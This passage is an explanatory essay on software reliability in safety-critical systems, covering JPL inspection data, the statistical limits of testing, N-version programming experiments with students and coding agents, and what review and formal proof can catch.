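The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs NASA's unmanned interplanetary missions, adopted Fagan's inspections in 1987. *An Analysis of Defect Densities Found During Software Inspections* (Kelly, Sherif and Hops, 1990) covers 203 of them from five projects. In a typical inspection, about five people spent a total of 28 hours on 35 pages. They found 4.2 major defects, which would make the system fail in operation or miss a requirement, and 13 minor ones. Fixing a defect at this stage took half an hour on average, while JPL projects reported spending 5 to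 17 hours per defect fixed during formal testing.

These inspections were very different from an ordinary pull request review. Nearly all the inspectors had taken a day-and-a-half course. They used checklists written for each type of document and came from groups with a stake in the product. The laboratory's assurance department, rather than the project, supplied 70% of the moderators. NASA also has independent assurance staff evaluate how well a team's inspections work, which hardly anyone does for pull request reviewers.

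The inspectors also worked more slowly. JPL's pages usually had 38 lines, so 35 pages is about 1,350 lines. Finding the defects in them took about 19 staff-hours. One person reviewing 200 lines an hour, the threshold for a rushed review, would finish in under seven hours. The comparison is rough because most of JPL's pages were requirements, designs and test plans rather than code.

JPL also had single reviewers audit some code. The inspection teams found about three times as many defects per page, even though much of the code they inspected was reused and the auditors read only new code. New code usually has more defects, so the teams' lead might have been larger if both groups had read similar code.

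Only 34 of the 203 inspections covered source code. The curve fitted by Kelly and colleagues gives about 1.7 defects found per page of requirements, 0.9 per page of architectural design, 0.5 per page of detailed design and 0.3 per page of code. A page of requirements isn't equivalent to a page of code, and earlier inspections may have removed mistakes that would otherwise have reached the code. Still, a project that reviews only code skips the documents where JPL found the most defects per page.

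The JPL data don't give a detection rate, because Kelly and colleagues didn't report how many defects the inspectors missed. They also excluded 11 inspections that broke the rules, so their averages describe inspections done properly.

### Why a detection rate isn't a failure probability

Even an exact detection rate wouldn't tell a manufacturer how often its product will hurt someone. An escaped defect does harm only if some input triggers it and the failure then leads to an injury. For each escaped defect,

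injuries per hour = times triggered per hour × chance that the failure injures someone

and the risk from the software is roughly the sum of these products. Suppose reviewers find nine of the ten defects in an infusion pump's software. If the tenth misprints the date in a log, the patients are safe. If it doubles the dose whenever a nurse changes the rate within a second of an alarm, it could kill. The detection rate is 90% in both cases.

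Defects also differ greatly in how often inputs trigger them. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Someone testing a single machine would almost certainly not see such a fault, but across 100,000 pumps running continuously, each fault of this kind would cause about 20 errors a year.

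Testers tend to find the defects that inputs trigger often, because those make the program fail soonest. A reviewer who reads all the code with equal care can notice a mistake in code that runs once in 5,000 years as easily as one in code that runs every second. A review that finds 30% of the defects might therefore remove some that no practical amount of testing would reveal.

### What testing can't establish

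Regulators often require critical aircraft systems to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure in a given system. Each aircraft has many critical systems, so the total risk is higher.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, calculated how long it would take to test for reliability of this order. They took a system that may fail with a probability of 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure is

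10 hours / 10⁻⁹ = 10¹⁰ hours, or about 1.14 million years

Testers who ran 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average for the first failure, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

Extrapolating from earlier progress hardly helps. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input was 98% after programmers had removed one bug and under 0.1% after they had removed six. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Testing works much better for a system that rarely receives an input. If a system received only one input a day and testers could try ten a second, testing to the same target would take about 16 months, but a flight control system handles ten or more inputs a second.

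Littlewood and Strigini asked instead what somebody with no other information should believe after watching a program run for t₀ hours without a failure. They put the chance that it survives another t hours at

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one and a 0.1% chance of running another million. For a 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours, the observer would first have to see the program run for a billion hours without failing.

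An observer can be more confident than this only if she has other evidence, such as knowledge of how a company designed and reviewed the program. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that such knowledge can fill so large a gap. Suppose a company has used the same methods on ten products, all of which met their reliability target. With no other information, the chance that the next product will meet its target is 11/12, or about 92%. This is encouraging, but it leaves an 8% chance that a life-critical product falls short. The calculation also assumes that someone has confirmed that the first ten met the target.

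Other researchers have been more optimistic about measuring reliability. Schneidewind (1997), in *Reliability Modeling for Safety-Critical Software*, argued that reliability predictions could increase trust in the Space Shuttle's flight software. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Neither claim contradicts Butler and Finelli, whose calculation applies to extremely low failure rates. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, but recognises that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

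Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini wrote that faster computers had made far more simulated testing possible, which left the main doubt as whether the test equipment could distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They still stood by their basic argument. Some targets had also become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor was allowed to fail at most once in a billion demands, compared with once in ten million for a reactor 20 years earlier.

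### What this means for relying on review

Suppose a program would fail dangerously about once in 10,000 hours if nobody checked it, and the target is once in a billion hours. The checks must reduce the failure rate by a factor of 100,000. A review that cuts the rate by 30% reduces it by a factor of 1.4. A review that cuts it by 90% reduces it by a factor of ten, so reaching the target would take four more equally effective, independent checks. No review in the studies by Fagan, Wagner or Braz and colleagues comes close to achieving the required reduction on its own.

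A manufacturer also can't use a defect detection rate to predict how reliable software will be. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that offers no guidance on making such predictions, because the available methods hadn't given trustworthy results.

Littlewood and Strigini suggested in 2011 that good development practice gives some reason to believe a program has no dangerous bugs left, because its purpose is to prevent and remove bugs. It doesn't support a claim that the program fails at most once in some number of hours. If careful reviewers who know an infusion pump find nothing wrong with its dose calculation, the manufacturer can be more confident that the calculation is right. But their approval doesn't indicate how often the pump will fail if they are wrong.

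### An example with two layers

A project normally relies on several checks, so the important figure is how many defects get past all of them. In an invented example, a program has 100 defects. Reviewers find 30 and testers then find 42 (60%) of the remaining 70, so 28 reach the product.

Now suppose the author misread a requirement and whoever wrote the tests misread it the same way. The code will pass those tests despite the mistake. If the tests find only 40% of the remaining 70 defects, 28 are caught and 42 reach the product.

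| | Tests based on a correct reading | Tests that share the misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Defects in the code | 100 | 100 |
| Left after review | 70 | 70 |
| Left after testing | 28 | 42 |
| Left if nobody had reviewed the code | 40 | 60 |

Review removes more defects when the tests are weak (18 instead of 12), but not enough to make up for the weak tests. Reviewers would have to find 53% of the defects, rather than 30%, to reduce the number of remaining defects from 42 to 28.

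A coding agent that writes both the code and its tests from one prompt could easily lead to the results in the second column. The reviewer may not be independent either. If she relied on the agent's description of the change and so found only 20% of the defects, 48 would reach the product.

### Whether separate authors make separate mistakes

In N-version programming, several teams work separately to write the same program from one specification, in the hope of avoiding shared mistakes. A computer runs all the versions and uses the answer that most of them give. If the versions fail independently, two of them will rarely be wrong at the same time.

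*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers told them not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

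The programs were good. Six never failed, and the average was about 700 failures per million inputs. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs. Based on their individual failure rates, this would have happened about 126 times if they had failed independently. Eight programs failed at once on two inputs.

The students made mistakes at the same difficult points. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is valid in mathematics but sometimes gives wrong results with a computer's limited precision. More than one checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that the points also lie on a line when the angle is 180 degrees. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as others.

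Littlewood and Strigini's explanation is that some inputs are harder than others for every program to handle correctly, much as some defects are harder for every reviewer to find. A reviewer may therefore tend to make mistakes in the same places as the author, even if the two have never spoken. This is only an inference, because Knight and Leveson compared programs, not reviewers.

The experiment started a long argument. Its main critic was Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of N-version programming. Most of what follows comes from *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (Knight and Leveson, 1990), which quotes the critics at length but is one side's account.

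Avizienis and his former students objected that the programming in Knight and Leveson's experiment had been casual and the testing inadequate. In their own experiment, only one pair of identical faults had turned up among the 82 faults that programmers removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs had failed less often than those in any of the critics' experiments with published failure rates. They also argued that identical faults were the wrong thing to count, since different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. As far as they could find, the critics hadn't tested whether the failures were independent.

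On that issue, Knight and Leveson have the stronger argument. They report that a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs confirmed their result, and that one of their critics had been on the experiment's team. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) appears to describe the same study. However, Lyu, who had been one of the critics, still called the correlation of faults debatable in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (2005), written with Cai and Vouk.

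Using several versions can reduce failures, and Knight and Leveson never claimed otherwise. Their published counts imply that a group of three students' programs would have had no correct majority on about 37 inputs in a million, a failure rate 19 times lower than a single program's. If the programs had failed independently, the group's rate would have been more than 600 times lower than a single program's.

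### The same experiment with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. Monperrus also argued against mandatory human review in *The End of Code Review*. The researchers gave the original specification to 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language. To qualify, a program had to compile and pass 200 random tests, and 48 did. The procedure included no human review.

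| | Students | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Average failures per million, one program | about 700 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 126 | 115 |
| Average failures per million, three programs voting | about 37 | 131 |

A single agent's program was more reliable than a single student's, but three agents' programs voting together were less reliable than three students'. Judging by the table, this is probably because many more of the agents' programs failed on each input where their failures coincided, although there were fewer such inputs. On the inputs where at least two programs failed, a random group of three agents' programs lacked a correct majority 31% of the time (131 out of 429), compared with 3% for the students' programs.

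Ron and colleagues emphasise the benefit of voting, which cut average failures by two-thirds, and report that 68% of the possible groups of three had no failures. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with agents is useful. For a safety-critical product, the other 32% matter just as much, because a manufacturer can't know beforehand whether its own group is one of them.

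They trace most of the errors to parts of the specification that are hard or ambiguous. Knight and Leveson used the same specification but thought it caused none of the common faults they found. This may be because their students could email questions and get answers, and the researchers told everyone when a question exposed a general flaw. The agents received the specification, 15 examples, a function for comparing numbers and a short instruction. If the questions and answers made the difference, a person who questions the requirements before anyone writes code might prevent more failures than a second agent would.

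Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern with 12 models on 224 contest-style problems. A vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When the same model wrote all the programs, the gain was under 30% of what independence would have given. Changing the programming language or the prompt made much less difference than changing the model. If tests share errors with code the way these programs shared errors with each other, a project should be wary of tests from the model that wrote the code.

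Neither experiment shows how AI-written code would perform in a real car or medical device. Contest problems aren't safety-critical, and the interceptor program is small. The students' versions were 327 to 1,004 lines long, whereas Knight and Leveson note that real-time systems may have millions of lines, with many of the faults in the connections between components.

### What each kind of check can catch

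The students' mistakes are useful for comparing methods because Knight and Leveson published some of them in detail. One student wrote

```
sam3pts(x[i], y[i], x[j], y[i], x[k], y[k])
```

to pass three points to a function. The fourth value should be `y[j]`, so the middle point has the wrong height. This made the program fail on 1,297 inputs in a million. A fault that rare has about a 77% chance of getting through 200 random tests, but a reviewer can see it in a single line if she compares the letters.

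The table gives a reasoned judgement of what four methods could do about such mistakes. Knight and Leveson didn't run this comparison. Requirements-based tests come from the written requirements rather than the code.

| Mistake | Human review | Static analysis | Requirements-based tests | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A function returns no value on one path | If she follows every path | Usually | If a test takes that path | Yes |
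| `y[i]` instead of `y[j]` | If she compares the values | Rarely, as the code is legal | If the wrong height changes the answer | Yes |
| The 180-degree case is missing | If she knows the geometry | No | If the tester thinks of it | If the specification covers it |
| Cosines compared instead of angles | If she knows numerical analysis | Rarely | Only in borderline cases | If the proof models the computer's arithmetic |
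| The requirement is wrong | If she knows the system | No | No | No |

Static analysis is the most dependable method for catching the first mistake, and it takes little effort to run on every change. None of the compilers the students used checked for that mistake. Tests run the real program, so they can also expose a faulty compiler or sensor. But Knight and Leveson report that Shimeall and Leveson studied eight versions of a program and found that even extensive testing was unlikely to reveal the faults that made versions fail together. Their explanation is that whoever writes the tests may overlook the same cases as the programmers.

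Human review appears in every row of the table, but how well it works depends each time on what the reviewer knows and how closely she reads. It is also the only method listed that can catch a wrong requirement. A project should therefore use a tool for the first row and save its reviewers' time for the last three.

### Formal proof

In a formal proof, engineers specify mathematically what a program must do, and software checks that the code does it for every possible input, including rare ones that tests might never encounter. The check is the same whether a person or a language model wrote the code.

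The difficulty is deciding what to prove. For an infusion pump, an engineer might specify that for every prescription

0 ≤ pump rate ≤ maximum safe rate

A program that always sets the rate to zero satisfies this specification, but the patient gets no medicine. The engineer could add that the pump must deliver the prescribed rate whenever it is within the safe range. The zero program then fails, but the specification still doesn't cover what should happen when there is air in the line. The proof also can't reveal that somebody entered the maximum in millilitres per minute when the pump works in millilitres per hour. Somebody who knows pumps and patients has to notice these omissions and errors.

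The person who checks the specification is fallible too. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, programmers rejected only about half of the wrong postconditions, and a formal specification is made of similar statements. Proof therefore still needs human review, but of the specification instead of the code. This is often an improvement, because the specification can be much shorter than the code and changes less often. An agent could rewrite the pump's dose calculation 50 times, and software could check every version against a specification that people had carefully reviewed once.

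The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends that developers state precisely what they claim about a system, since no system can be dependable in every respect. Precise claims would make this review easier, because a reviewer can check "the pump never exceeds the prescribed rate by more than 5%" against what a patient can tolerate, while "the pump is safe" gives her little to check.

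Proof has other limits. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that proofs can contain errors, and that they apply to a mathematical description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real device. In 2011 they wrote that the tools had improved but that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Johnson and Butler write in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is practical only for systems that engineers have designed with it in mind. A manufacturer probably couldn't apply it to all of a large program that agents had already written.

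### What evidence from use would require

Neither Ron and colleagues nor Nogueira and colleagues studied their programs in service, so their results aren't field data. Useful field data on AI-written safety-critical code would have to record which parts AI wrote, who reviewed them, how long the devices ran and every dangerous failure.

Suppose a manufacturer did keep such records for 10,000 infusion pumps that ran continuously for a year, or about 88 million hours in total. If none of them failed dangerously, Littlewood and Strigini's formula would give even odds of another 88 million hours without a dangerous failure, which is still well short of a billion hours.

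The result would apply only to pumps in similar use with the same software. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse this could make the program. Regaining confidence requires running the changed program for a long time without a failure. If coding agents changed the software every week, the pumps would together run each version for at most 1.7 million hours before the next one replaced it.
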